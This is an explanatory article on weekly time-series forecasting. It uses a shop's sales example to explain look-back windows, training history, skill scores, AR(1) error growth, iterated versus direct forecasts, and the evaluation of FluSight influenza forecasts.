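# Forecast horizon and look-back window in weekly time-series forecasting

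## Horizon, look-back window and training history

A time series is a record of one quantity at regular intervals, and forecasting it means estimating later values from the recorded ones. Suppose a shop has weekly sales of one product for the past 156 weeks, or three years, and wants to forecast the next 13 weeks to plan a quarter's orders. This is an ordinary setup. *The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025), for example, forecasts weekly sales from 46 retailers 13 weeks ahead, using only products with at least three years of data.

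The shop makes its forecast at the end of week 156. That week is the *forecast origin*, and the forecast may not use anything that happens after it. The *lead time*, h, is the number of weeks from the origin to the week being forecast, so week 157 has a lead time of 1 and week 169 a lead time of 13. The *forecast horizon*, H, is the longest lead time in the forecast, here 13 weeks. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) instead uses h for the horizon, and other authors use "horizon" for a single lead time. The distinction matters because a 13-week forecast consists of 13 forecasts, and the one for next week is usually much easier to make than the one for 13 weeks ahead.

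The *look-back window*, L, is the number of most recent weeks the model takes as input for each forecast. With L = 8, the shop's model takes only weeks 149 to 156. The *training history*, T, is the span of past data the forecaster uses to estimate the model's parameters, the numbers that turn inputs into forecasts. The shop can use up to 156 weeks of training history.

Another length, *process memory*, is a property of the sales themselves rather than of any model. It is how far back past values still help predict the next one, for someone who already knows the process that generates the series. In *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026) write the next value as a function of the last P values plus unpredictable noise, so the memory is P. Correlation can extend much further back than this. Suppose P = 1 and 80 per cent of any excess over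 average sales carries over into the following week. Sales from four weeks ago then still correlate with this week's at 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 0.41. But they add nothing for someone who knows last week's sales and the 80 per cent rule, because all their influence passes through the weeks in between.

The shop does not know the 80 per cent rule, so it has to estimate it, ideally from as many weeks of data as it can get. A process with a memory of one week may therefore need a look-back window of one week but a training history of three years.

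### Two meanings of "more history"

The lengths of the look-back window and the training history can be chosen separately. *Efficient Deep Learning for Short-Term Solar Irradiance Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes models for Ho Chi Minh City with a look-back window of 24 hours and a training history of eight years (2011 to 2018), nearly three thousand times as long. Similarly, a weekly model can train on ten years of sales and use only the last eight weeks as input for each forecast.

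After training, the look-back window can also keep moving forward while the training history stays fixed. In one version of his retail experiment, Zanotti refitted every model each week as new sales came in. In another, he fitted the models once and froze their parameters for a 52-week test period, while the forecast origin kept moving forward. For averages of several models, freezing the parameters reduced accuracy by less than 3 per cent on the weekly data. Zanotti attributes this to the stability of the series, which had no large structural changes, so the result may not hold for a shop in a fast-changing market.

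Some methods have no fixed window at all. Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level of sales and updates it every week:

new level = α × latest sales + (1 − α) × old level, with α above 0 and at most 1.

MathWorld's reference page *Exponential Smoothing* writes the rule out week by week, showing that sales from j weeks before the origin have a weight of α(1 − α)^j. With α = 0.3, the latest week has a weight of 0.30, the week before it 0.21, and the week ten weeks back less than 0.01. The last eight weeks hold 94 per cent of the weight. With α = 0.1, the same eight weeks hold only 57 per cent, and it takes 29 weeks to reach 95 per cent. So α controls how much the forecast relies on older sales, as the length of a look-back window does, but the weights shrink gradually instead of dropping to zero at a cutoff. The shop would normally choose the α that forecasts best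 over its whole training history.

"More history" can therefore mean a longer input to each forecast or more past data for training. A simple count shows how much these differ for a model with a fixed window.

### Counting the training examples

Such a model learns from input-output pairs: L consecutive weeks as the input, and the H weeks that followed as the output it should have produced. Slide a frame of L + H weeks along the series, one week at a time, and every position gives one pair. The earliest possible origin is week L and the latest is week T − H, which makes

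T − L − H + 1 pairs.

*Multivariate time-series forecasting of ASTRI-Horn monitoring data* (2026), a study of a telescope's motors, gives an example with 10 samples and a frame of 8, five for input and three for output. The frame fits in three positions.

For the shop, with T = 156 and H = 13, the count depends on the window like this:

| Look-back window L | Training pairs | Weeks that ever serve as a target | Pairs that fit with no shared weeks |
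|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 136 | 148 | 7 |
| 26 | 118 | 130 | 4 |
| 52 | 92 | 104 | 2 |
| 104 | 40 | 52 | 1 |

An extra year of "history" for the shop could mean a longer training history or a longer look-back window. Adding the year to the training history, with L still at 8, raises the number of pairs from 136 to 188. Adding it to the look-back window, with T still at 156, lowers the number from 136 to 84. Each of those 84 pairs has a longer input, which may make up for having fewer pairs if the older weeks help the model forecast. A longer training history can also cause problems, because the oldest pairs may come from before a *structural break*, a lasting change in the process that generates the series, such as a competitor opening nearby.

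With L = 104, the first two years of sales serve only as inputs and every target week falls in the third year, so the training targets include only one Christmas (third column of the table).

The pairs are also not independent. With L = 8, each pair spans 21 weeks and shares 20 of them with its neighbour. A week in the middle of the record is a target in 13 pairs and an input in 8 more. In *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) study how to remove the influence of particular observations from a trained model. Doing this properly means dropping every pair whose input or output includes any of those observations. If a broken till spoiled one week in the middle of the shop's record, the shop would have to drop 21 of its 136 pairs.

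The 136 overlapping pairs provide less information than 136 independent pairs would, and how much less depends on how closely neighbouring weeks resemble each other. The last column counts only pairs with no weeks in common, which understates the information available because each step of the frame adds one new week. The difference between the two counts is severe for L = 104, which has 40 overlapping pairs but only one non-overlapping pair.

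Overlap also rules out randomly shuffling examples into training and test sets, as is usual in machine learning. Near-copies of the test pairs would end up in the training set, and the test would overstate the model's accuracy. The solar study split its data by date for a related reason, to keep the model from learning from future samples.

A *local model* is fitted to a single series, so a shop with 1,000 products would need 1,000 local models, each trained on its own product's 136 pairs. A *global model* has one set of parameters fitted to all the series together, so 1,000 products supply 136,000 pairs. To forecast one product, a global model still uses only that product's recent weeks as input. In the basic case, the same is true of time-series foundation models, which are large global models pretrained on many series from elsewhere.

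Weekly data make all these counts small. A year yields 52 weekly observations, compared with 8,760 hourly ones. The main repeating pattern in a weekly series is generally the yearly one, which is about 52.18 weeks long, so the shop's 156-week record contains it only three times. Many real series are even shorter. *A Strong Baseline for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2020) tests its method on six weekly data sets, and in five of them no series is longer than 148 weeks. The solar-power series stop at 44 weeks, so a 52-week look-back window would give no training pairs.

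### Error, baselines and skill

The most common score for a set of forecasts is the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between the forecasts and the actual values. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 20 units counts as much as four errors of 10. Many studies instead use the mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them.

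An error of 44 squared units tells the shop very little by itself. It needs a simple forecast to compare with. The *persistence forecast* repeats the last observed value at every lead time. The *seasonal naive forecast* repeats the value from the same week a year earlier, so its forecast for week 157 is whatever the shop sold in week 105. *Skill* is the proportional reduction in error against a baseline of this kind:

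skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast that ties with the baseline has 0, and one that does worse has a negative skill. Suppose the shop sold 120 units in week 156, and the next three weeks go as follows:

| | Week 157 | Week 158 | Week 159 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 110 | 130 | 100 | |
| The shop's model | 112 | 122 | 108 | 44 |
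| Persistence | 120 | 120 | 120 | 200 |
| Seasonal naive | 104 | 126 | 106 | 29.3 |

A skill figure is meaningful only if its baseline and error measure are stated. The model's skill is high against persistence, at 1 − 44/200 = 0.78, but against the seasonal naive forecast it is 1 − 44/29.3, or about −0.5, so the shop would have done better to copy last year's figures. Using the square roots of the mean squared errors lowers the 0.78 to 0.53.

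Hewamalage and colleagues complain that papers at leading AI conferences regularly compare new methods with unsuitable baselines, such as non-seasonal models on strongly seasonal series. Persistence can be hard to beat. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each value equals the last one plus an unpredictable step with an average of zero, persistence is the best possible forecast, so any method that appears to beat it does so by chance.

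Zanotti reports the root mean squared scaled error, a ratio that resembles a skill score but isn't quite one. For weekly data, its numerator comes from forecasts up to 13 weeks ahead, and its denominator from persistence forecasts one week ahead over the training weeks. Every method he tried on the weekly series scored above 1, and the best scored 1.478. These scores don't show whether persistence was more accurate, because forecasting up to 13 weeks ahead is harder than forecasting one week ahead. A fair skill score compares the forecast and the baseline on the same weeks and at the same lead times.

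### Testing from many origins

Neither three weeks of sales nor one 13-week forecast is nearly enough to judge a model by. Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that when a test uses only one origin, an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model look better than a good one. *Rolling-origin evaluation* repeats the test from successive origins. The forecaster picks an early origin, fits the model to the data up to that week, forecasts the next H weeks and records the errors, then moves the origin forward, usually by a week, and repeats the process. The training history can grow with each step or keep a fixed length by dropping its oldest weeks. Zanotti let it grow, as is common when series are short.

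The rule about the origin has to hold at every step. A test week at one origin becomes training data at a later one, so it is easy to leak future information into the model by accident. This happens, for instance, if the forecaster rescales the whole series by its overall average before starting.

If the shop reserves its last 52 weeks for testing, it can test a 13-week forecast from 40 origins. Successive forecasts share 12 of their 13 target weeks, so the 40 tests are not independent, and all of them fall within a single year. Reserving those weeks also reduces the training data. At the first test origin, week 104, a model with an eight-week window has 84 training pairs and one with a 52-week window has 40. A model with a 104-week window has none, so the shop could fit a model with a two-year window to its full record but could not test it over a whole year.

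## Why accuracy falls as lead time grows

Accuracy falls as lead time grows because more unpredictable events can occur between the forecast origin and the week being forecast. A forecast for week 169 is exposed to thirteen weeks of these events, compared with one week for a forecast for week 157. How much accuracy falls depends on how long each event keeps affecting sales. The shop's 80 per cent rule is simple enough that this loss can be calculated exactly.

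### A first-order autoregression

Let y be the gap between a week's sales and their long-run average. Under the rule, each week's gap is a fixed fraction φ of the previous week's gap, plus a random shock e:

y(t+1) = φ·y(t) + e(t+1).

The shocks average zero, have variance s² and are independent of each other. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregression, or AR(1). Applying the rule twice gives y(t+2) = φ²·y(t) + φ·e(t+1) + e(t+2), and applying it h times gives

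y(t+h) = φ^h·y(t) + [e(t+h) + φ·e(t+h−1) + … + φ^(h−1)·e(t+1)].

At the origin the forecaster knows y(t) but none of the shocks in the brackets. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is therefore φ^h·y(t), and the bracketed terms are its error. If the shop averages 100 units a week and sold 120 in week 156, y(t) is 20. With φ = 0.8, the forecast is 116 units for week 157 and 112.8 for week 158, and it falls to 101.1 by week 169.

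Because the shocks are independent, their variances add up:

error variance at lead h = s²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^(2h−2)) = s²(1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²).

Suppose the shocks have a standard deviation of 12 units, so that s² = 144. The expected squared error is then 144 at one week, 236 at two weeks, 333 at four and 399 at thirteen. Each extra week adds less than the one before, because a shock in week 157 has mostly faded by week 169. The ceiling is s²/(1 − φ²) = 400, which is the variance of sales around their average. Someone who ignored recent sales and forecast 100 units every time would have an expected squared error of 400 at every lead time. Dividing the model's error by this ceiling gives a very simple result:

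skill against the long-run mean = φ^(2h).

This is the square of the correlation between sales h weeks apart. At four weeks that correlation is 0.41, so the skill is 0.17.

| Lead time (weeks) | Skill against the mean, φ = 0.8 | Skill against the mean, φ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 13 | 0.003 | 0.26 |
| 26 | below 0.001 | 0.07 |

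Raising φ from 0.8 to 0.95 has a large effect on skill at long leads. Skill halves every 1.6 weeks when φ is 0.8 and every 6.8 weeks when it is 0.95. The series with the higher φ is as predictable 13 weeks ahead as the other is three weeks ahead. All these figures assume that the forecaster knows φ and the average exactly. Estimating them from data adds some further error.

### Three baselines for one forecast

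The long-run mean is only one possible baseline. The persistence forecast for lead h is y(t), so its error is the bracketed shocks plus (φ^h − 1)·y(t). Its variance works out at 2(1 − φ^h) times the variance of sales. Dividing the model's error by this gives (1 + φ^h)/2, and so

skill against persistence = (1 − φ^h)/2.

This *rises* with lead time towards a limit of one half. The next table compares the shop's forecast, with φ = 0.8, against three baselines. The comparison is for sales with no yearly pattern, so the seasonal naive forecast copies an irrelevant old week and has an expected squared error of 800 at every lead time.

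| Lead time (weeks) | Squared error, model | Squared error, persistence | Skill against mean | Skill against persistence | Skill against seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 160 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 333 | 472 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 389 | 666 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 13 | 399 | 756 | 0.003 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The model's error nearly triples between one week and thirteen weeks ahead, but its skill against persistence more than quadruples because persistence gets worse faster. Persistence carries all of week 156's unusual 20 units forward to a time when almost none of them remain, and from four weeks ahead it does worse than a flat forecast of 100. A software vendor could truthfully tell the shop that its model cuts the error of a naive forecast by 47 per cent at 13 weeks, even though the model is hardly better than the average at that lead.

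The fair baseline depends on the series. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) take the long-run mean as the natural baseline for a stationary series, roughly one that keeps returning to a fixed average. They consider persistence the better choice for a series that wanders without returning.

### Random walks, yearly cycles and chaos

The standard wandering series is the random walk, which is the same equation with φ = 1. Shocks never fade, so the error variance is h·s², which grows in proportion to lead time without limit. With the same shocks as before, the expected squared error rises from 144 at one week to 1,872 at thirteen weeks, and the typical error rises from 12 units to 43. The model's forecast is the same as the persistence forecast, so its skill against that baseline is zero at every lead time.

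Judging a forecast of a random walk against the series' average is misleading, because a random walk has no long-run average to return to. The average over a test period is a poor forecast, and it gets worse the longer the test and the further the series wanders. Breitung and Knüppel note that skill measured against this average then tends towards 1 whether or not the forecast has any predictive content. They avoid this by testing forecasts of the changes from one period to the next.

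Forecast errors at short lead times do little to show whether a series is mean-reverting or a random walk. If s² is the one-week error variance, the two-week error variance is 1.90·s² for a first-order autoregressive series with φ = 0.95 and 2·s² for a random walk, a difference too small to detect in three years of sales. At 13 weeks, the variances are 7.6·s² and 13·s².

A stable yearly cycle has the opposite effect. Suppose the shop's sales also follow a smooth yearly wave that reaches 30 units above and below the average. The wave has a variance of 450, which brings the total variance to 850. If the forecaster knows the wave and it repeats exactly, it adds nothing to the error at any lead. Skill against a flat average is then 0.83 at one week, 0.53 at thirteen weeks and still 0.53 at a year. Against a baseline that already includes the wave, skill is φ^(2h) again, or 0.003 at thirteen weeks.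 A high score at long leads may therefore come entirely from knowing the time of year. Real cycles vary in size and timing, so the forecaster also has to estimate them.

Forecasts of a chaotic system fail even without random shocks, because the rule that generates the series magnifies small differences in the starting point, and nobody measures that point perfectly. For example, under the rule "next x = 4x(1 − x)", a starting value of 0.300 leads to 0.994 after three steps, and 0.301 leads to 0.996. After eight steps the values are 0.448 and 0.719. Errors under this rule double at each step on average, until they are as large as the range of the series. Measuring the start ten times more accurately therefore adds only three or four steps of useful forecast.

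Weather is the best-known example. In *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, Galbraith (1999) put the limit for forecasting daily departures from seasonal norms at about ten days for temperature and somewhat less for rain and snow. In *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, Galbraith and Tkacz (2007) reported that forecasts for the public usually stopped at seven days. These figures are old, but they suggest that a shop whose sales depend on the weather can use daily weather forecasts for only the first week or two of a thirteen-week sales forecast. Averages over longer periods can be predictable further ahead. Galbraith reports that forecasts of monthly average temperature were useful for up to about eleven months.

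### How far ahead a forecast is useful

Economists have tried to define a similar limit for economic series. The AR(1) formula does not give one, because φ^(2h) approaches zero as h grows but never reaches it.

Diebold and Kilian (2001), in *Measuring predictability*, avoid a cutoff and ask how predictable a series is at a given lead. They compare the expected loss at a short lead j with the expected loss at a long lead k, where "loss" can be squared error or any other reasonable penalty:

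P = 1 − (expected loss at lead j ÷ expected loss at lead k).

For an AR(1) with squared error, P approaches φ^(2j) as k grows. Unlike skill against the mean, P also works for a random walk, where it equals 1 − j/k. Its value then depends heavily on the choice of k, so a 13-week forecast scores 0.75 when k is 52 weeks and 0.50 when k is 26.

Diebold and Kilian applied the measure to quarterly US investment, with k set at 40 quarters. Predictability was close to 80 per cent one quarter ahead, about 20 per cent a year ahead and essentially zero beyond two years. It varied widely between the components of investment. Changes in business inventories were almost unpredictable beyond a year, while spending on structures was still more than 20 per cent predictable five years ahead. A shop that forecasts many products can expect their predictability to vary in a similar way.

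Galbraith (2003), in *Content horizons for univariate time-series forecasts*, defines the *content horizon* as the lead time beyond which a model's forecasts are no better than the average of past data. Such a limit can exist in practice because the model has more parameters to estimate than the average does. At short leads, the information in recent data outweighs the extra estimation error, but at long leads there may be too little information left. In simulations of a second-order autoregression, in which each value depends on the previous two, Galbraith found a skill at 20 steps ahead of −0.009 with 100 observations and −0.0002 with 400.

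Losses this small hardly matter, so a threshold above zero is more useful. Galbraith also gives the longest lead at which skill is still at least 5 per cent. With 400 observations, this is one step for φ = 0.4 and six steps for φ = 0.8. The formula φ^(2h) gives the same answers, and for φ = 0.95 it gives 29 steps. By this standard, the shop's 13-week forecast would be worth making for the series with φ = 0.95, but for the one with φ = 0.8 only the first six weeks would be useful, and the other seven would be close to the average.

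The answer also depends on what the forecaster is predicting. Galbraith and Tkacz compare monthly inflation with annual inflation measured every month. Successive annual figures share eleven of their twelve months, so annual inflation generally looks much more predictable. Suppose the shop makes a 13-week forecast of its total sales over the 52 weeks ending on the forecast date. When it makes the forecast, 39 of those weeks have already happened, so the forecast will look excellent even if the shop knows nothing about the other 13. A content horizon for weekly sales is therefore a poor guide to the one for monthly totals or rolling averages.

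Breitung and Knüppel turned the idea into a statistical test that needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, so it also works for human forecasters. The test checks whether the forecast's squared error is significantly below the variance of the series, starting at the shortest lead and moving to the next until the check fails. A second version checks whether forecasts and outcomes have a significantly positive correlation.

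They tested quarterly forecasts, made up to six quarters ahead, that Consensus Economics had collected from professional forecasters between 1996 and 2016 for the euro area and seven large economies. For growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the median limit was 1.5 quarters on the first test and 2 on the second. This agrees with Galbraith's estimate of about two quarters, which came from simple autoregressions for the United States and Canada. The experts' additional information apparently did not help them forecast much further ahead.

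A weakness of the first test is that it uses the average of the test period, which no forecaster could have known in advance. In the journal version of the paper, Breitung and Knüppel (2021) also compare forecasts with a *recursive mean*, the average of the data available at each origin. This is a fairer benchmark because, as in rolling-origin evaluation, it uses no data from after the origin.

Small samples are a bigger problem for weekly forecasters. In one of the 2018 simulations, an AR(1) was in principle predictable at least four steps ahead. With 50 or 100 forecasts, the tests detected this in only 1 to 3 per cent of runs, and their most common estimate of the limit was one step. A user would have lost little by stopping there, because the estimated model's squared error two steps ahead was 1 to 3 per cent above the variance of the test data. But the shop has only 40 overlapping test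 origins, too few to tell a true limit of six weeks from one of ten.

### Iterated and direct forecasts

A forecast more than one week ahead can be iterated or direct. An *iterated* forecast uses a model that predicts only the next week. It predicts week 157, treats that prediction as data to predict week 158, and so on to week 169. A *direct* forecast fits a separate relationship for each lead, for example by regressing sales on sales 13 weeks earlier. For the AR(1), the iterated method estimates φ once and raises it to the power h, whereas the direct method estimates each φ^h separately.

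Iteration is efficient when the model is right. With 156 weeks of data and a true φ of 0.8, standard large-sample formulas give the estimate of φ a typical error of about 0.05. The true coefficient at 13 weeks is 0.055. The iterated estimate of it has a typical error of about 0.04, and the direct estimate about 0.17, three times the size of the coefficient. The direct method has slightly fewer pairs to learn from, 143 instead of 155, but its estimate is noisier mainly because each 13-week-ahead outcome contains thirteen weeks of shocks, and neighbouring outcomes share most of them. Even so, estimation error adds only about 12 to an expected squared forecast error of 399 with the direct method, and less than 1 with the iterated method.

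When the model is wrong, iteration repeats its error at every step. Suppose half the variance in sales comes from a slow-moving level with φ = 0.95 and the other half from independent one-week blips. Sales in neighbouring weeks then have a correlation of 0.475. An AR(1) fitted to them predicts that 47.5 per cent of any gap from the mean will remain after one week and 0.475⁴, or 5 per cent, after four. The actual correlation at four weeks is 0.41, because the slow level has hardly moved. With unlimited data, the direct forecast would have a skill of 0.17 at four weeks and the iterated one 0.04. An iterated model that uses more past weeks can average out the blips and recover most of the lost skill.

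Theory alone does not settle the choice between direct and iterated forecasts. In the classic experiment, *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) forecast 170 monthly US economic series, most of them running from 1959 to 2002, at 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. They used autoregressions on one series or on pairs of series. Some models used a fixed 4 or 12 past months, and for others the number was chosen by one of two statistical criteria. From 1979 onwards, they re-estimated every model each month using only the data up to that month.

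Iterated forecasts usually had the lower squared error, especially when the model could use many past months. The gains were modest, as expected if they came mainly from less noisy estimates. They also grew with lead time, which is evidence against the common belief that iterating for many steps is dangerous. For these series, noise in long direct regressions was evidently a bigger problem than compounding errors. The exceptions were wages, prices and money, where direct forecasts beat iterated forecasts from models that used few past months, but not those from models that used many. The example with the slow level and the blips shows the same pattern.

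Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, reach a similar conclusion from theory and simulations. Iterated forecasts are more accurate where estimation error is the main concern, in small samples and at long leads, while direct forecasts may be more accurate where the model leaves out part of the dynamics. Most weekly series are much shorter than the 44 years of monthly data in the 2006 study, which should make iteration more attractive. But a model that misses a yearly pattern is badly misspecified, which may favor direct forecasts.

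### Training for 720 steps to forecast 96

Most neural networks for long forecasts are direct, meaning that one network produces all H values at once and shares most of its parameters between near and distant leads. Researchers usually train a separate network for each horizon they test, which seems wasteful because a forecast of 720 steps already contains a forecast of the first 96.

In *To See Far, Look Close*, Ma, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the first part of a long forecast is as accurate as a short one. They trained eight recent models to output 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps. The table gives the squared errors of six of these models on the first 96 steps only, each with an input of 720 steps. ETTh1 is an hourly electricity data set, and the Weather data set has a reading every ten minutes.

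| Model | ETTh1, trained for 96 | ETTh1, trained for 720 | Weather, trained for 96 | Weather, trained for 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.404 | 0.411 | 0.168 | 0.169 |
| PatchTST | 0.405 | 0.479 | 0.150 | 0.167 |
| iTransformer | 0.392 | 0.473 | 0.174 | 0.177 |
| TimeMixer | 0.384 | 0.412 | 0.154 | 0.158 |
| TimeBridge | 0.414 | 0.428 | 0.149 | 0.167 |
| TimeBase | 0.627 | 0.717 | 0.187 | 0.255 |

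Training a network to forecast 720 steps made its forecasts of the first 96 worse in every row, by between 2 and 21 per cent on ETTh1 and by between 1 and 36 per cent on Weather. Ma and colleagues propose that this results from a conflict during training. A network learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its error. Ma and colleagues split the 720 steps into four segments and used the gradient to calculate the adjustment that would reduce each segment's error. The nearest and most distant segments often required unrelated or even opposite adjustments. The network's actual adjustment agreed most with the one for the most distant segment and least with the one for the nearest.

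Part of that last result follows from the segments' unequal lengths. The training error averages over all steps equally, and the most distant segment, steps 337 to 720, contains 53 per cent of them, while the nearest contains 13 per cent. Giving near steps more weight might therefore help as much as shortening the output.

DLinear, a simple linear model, is a useful check because it has separate weights for every future step, so near and distant steps share no parameters. Its loss of accuracy from training on long horizons was among the smallest. But on the first 96 steps of ETTh1, it scored 0.369 when trained to forecast 192 steps and 0.404 when trained to forecast 96. Conflicting gradients can't explain this 9 per cent difference in DLinear. Details such as when training stopped probably affect the scores too, and may explain some of the smaller differences in the table.

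The proposed remedy, *Evolutionary Forecasting*, forecasts in blocks. A model trained to forecast 96 steps predicts the first 96, adds them to the end of its input, drops the oldest 96 values and predicts the next 96. Reaching 720 steps takes eight rounds instead of the 720 that one-step iteration would need. On ETTh1, all eight models forecast 720 steps more accurately this way than when trained for 720 directly. PatchTST's error fell from 0.521 to 0.455 and iTransformer's from 0.553 to 0.476. On the Weather dataset, at least six of the eight did worse, with iTransformer's error rising from 0.352 to 0.382.

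Ma and colleagues also report that matching the training output to the test horizon gave the best result in only 23.2 per cent of cases on ETTh1 and 30.0 per cent on Weather, which they read as refuting the usual practice. But each comparison had four output lengths, so a matched length would come out best about 25 per cent of the time by chance. The results show that matching has no special advantage, which is a weaker claim than that short outputs are better. The paper's comparison of a single block-iterated model with separately trained direct models also favours the block-iterated one, because it counts ties as wins and one tie is guaranteed, at the horizon where the two are the same model.

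The tests included one weekly data set, on influenza-like illness, with inputs and outputs of 24 to 60 weeks. With the shortest input, direct forecasting tended to come out ahead. DLinear reading 24 weeks had an error of 4.749 on 60-week forecasts when trained for 60 weeks, and 4.913 when trained for 24 and iterated. The reason may be how little real data iteration had left to work with. After the first block of 24 predicted weeks, the input contains nothing but predictions, whereas on ETTh1 a model with a 720-step input still has some real data in the eighth block. On the first 24 weeks, training for 60 weeks instead of 24 hardly mattered, with errors of 6.181 and 6.150. (The 60-week errors are lower than the 24-week ones probably because longer forecasts fit into fewer positions in the test period, so the averages weight its weeks differently.)

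A model that outputs all 13 weeks of a forecast at once needs no iteration, and it has far fewer distant leads than the 624 extra steps in the hourly experiment. The conflict would be a bigger concern if the shop trained one model to forecast a full year and then used only the first month.

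## How fast skill falls in real weekly forecasts

Every week of the influenza season, research teams send the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) forecasts of hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza. This project, FluSight, is a stricter test than most published experiments because the teams submit their forecasts before the outcomes exist. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) scored two seasons of these forecasts in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. In each season, 26 teams forecast weekly admissions one to four weeks ahead for the country, the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico.

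The teams usually submitted on a Monday, and "one week ahead" meant the week ending that Saturday. In later seasons, CDC asked for "the current week" and the three weeks after it. These are the same four weeks under different names, so the lead times are comparable across seasons.

Each forecast consists of 23 quantiles, which are values the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. The middle quantile is the median, and the other 22 pair up into 11 prediction intervals. For example, the 2.5 and 97.5 per cent quantiles are the ends of a 95 per cent interval. CDC builds an ensemble forecast by taking the median of the teams' values at each quantile. Its baseline is a persistence forecast with intervals. The baseline's median is last week's figure at all four leads, and its spread comes from past week-to-week changes.

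### Scoring a range of outcomes

*Coverage* is the percentage of outcomes that fall inside an interval, so a 95 per cent interval should have a coverage of 95. A forecaster could get high coverage by making every interval enormous. Evaluations therefore pair coverage with the *weighted interval score* (WIS), which penalises both width and misses. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, set out the formula. An interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α scores

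interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the outcome to the interval,

where the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. With K intervals, the full score is

WIS = [½ × |outcome − median| + sum of (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½).

A lower weighted interval score (WIS) is better. Suppose a state's forecast has a median of 100 admissions, a 50 per cent interval of 85 to 115 and a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 150. If 160 people are admitted, the median contributes 30, the 50 per cent interval 52.5 and the 95 per cent interval 12.25. Dividing the total by 2.5 gives a WIS of 37.9. If exactly 100 people are admitted, only the widths of the intervals add to the score, and the WIS is 3.9.

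A forecast that put every quantile at 100 would score 60 in the first case and 0 in the second, the same as its absolute error. The WIS is therefore a form of absolute error, measured in admissions, that gives credit for expressing uncertainty. Dividing a model's WIS by the baseline's gives the *relative WIS*, and one minus that ratio is a measure of skill.

### Coverage from one to four weeks ahead

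Five of the teams' 21 models beat the persistence baseline in 2021–22, and 11 of 16 did in 2022–23. The ensemble beat it in both seasons.

The ensemble's relative WIS was 0.82 in the first season and 0.77 in the second, so its skill was 0.18 and 0.23. Its skill on the absolute error of the median was only 0.14 and 0.11. Much of its advantage over persistence therefore came from describing uncertainty better, and less from better central forecasts.

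These scores average all four leads. Mathis and colleagues report that accuracy declined from one to four weeks ahead in both seasons, and they give the coverage of the 95 per cent intervals at each lead:

| Lead time (weeks) | Ensemble, 2021–22 | Baseline, 2021–22 | Ensemble, 2022–23 | Baseline, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 85.8 | 78.7 |
| 2 | 86.1 | 84.2 | 81.6 | 74.3 |
| 3 | 85.2 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 71.3 |
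| 4 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 77.9 | 69.9 |

The ensemble's coverage fell by 6 points over three weeks in the first season and by 8 in the second. The baseline's coverage hardly changed in the first season and fell by 9 points in the second.

Coverage can stay at 95 per cent at every lead even as accuracy falls, provided the forecaster widens the intervals in step with the error. In the first-order autoregression with φ = 0.8, the shop's 95 per cent interval should grow from about 24 units either side of the forecast at one week to 39 at thirteen weeks. The FluSight intervals were too narrow at one week and did not widen fast enough after that. If the errors had followed a normal distribution, the ensemble's intervals in 2022–23 would have needed to be about a third wider at one week and 60 per cent wider at four weeks. These figures are rough because a few very bad weeks caused much of the shortfall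 in coverage.

Some models avoided the decline in coverage and were still accurate. One from the University of Massachusetts had coverage of 96 per cent at both one and four weeks in 2021–22, with a relative WIS of 0.85, slightly worse than the ensemble's. In 2022–23, Carnegie Mellon University's model had coverage of 86 to 87 per cent at all four leads, and its relative WIS of 0.67 was better than the ensemble's 0.77.

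Wide intervals make forecasts harder to use for planning. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 5, 2025* (2025) gives an ensemble forecast of 7,300 to 33,000 national admissions for the week ending March 22, less than three weeks away. The top of that range is 4.5 times the bottom. A hospital could use it to plan for a decline in admissions, but not for a particular number of beds. The state forecasts in CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 11, 2026* (2026) stop at two weeks after the current one.

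### Error growth at each lead

A South African study gives errors at separate leads. *Assessing the Utility of Over‐The‐Counter Medication to Track Influenza Season Timing* includes a regression that forecasts weekly influenza detections from past detections, one to five weeks ahead. Its root mean squared errors can be compared with the error growth that the autoregression formula predicts:

| Series | Error at 1 week | Error at 5 weeks | Ratio |
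|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 11.93 | 24.78 | 2.08 |
| Gauteng | 3.43 | 6.43 | 1.87 |
| Western Cape | 6.70 | 10.37 | 1.55 |
| KwaZulu-Natal | 2.62 | 3.71 | 1.42 |
| Theory, random walk | | | 2.24 |
| Theory, φ = 0.95 | | | 2.03 |
| Theory, φ = 0.8 | | | 1.57 |

The national error grew about as fast as theory predicts for a very persistent series. In two of the three provinces, the error grew at about the rate predicted for φ = 0.8, or more slowly. Provincial counts are smaller and probably noisier, which raises the error at one week and leaves less room for it to grow. The ratios do not show whether growth slowed with each extra week, as the formula predicts.

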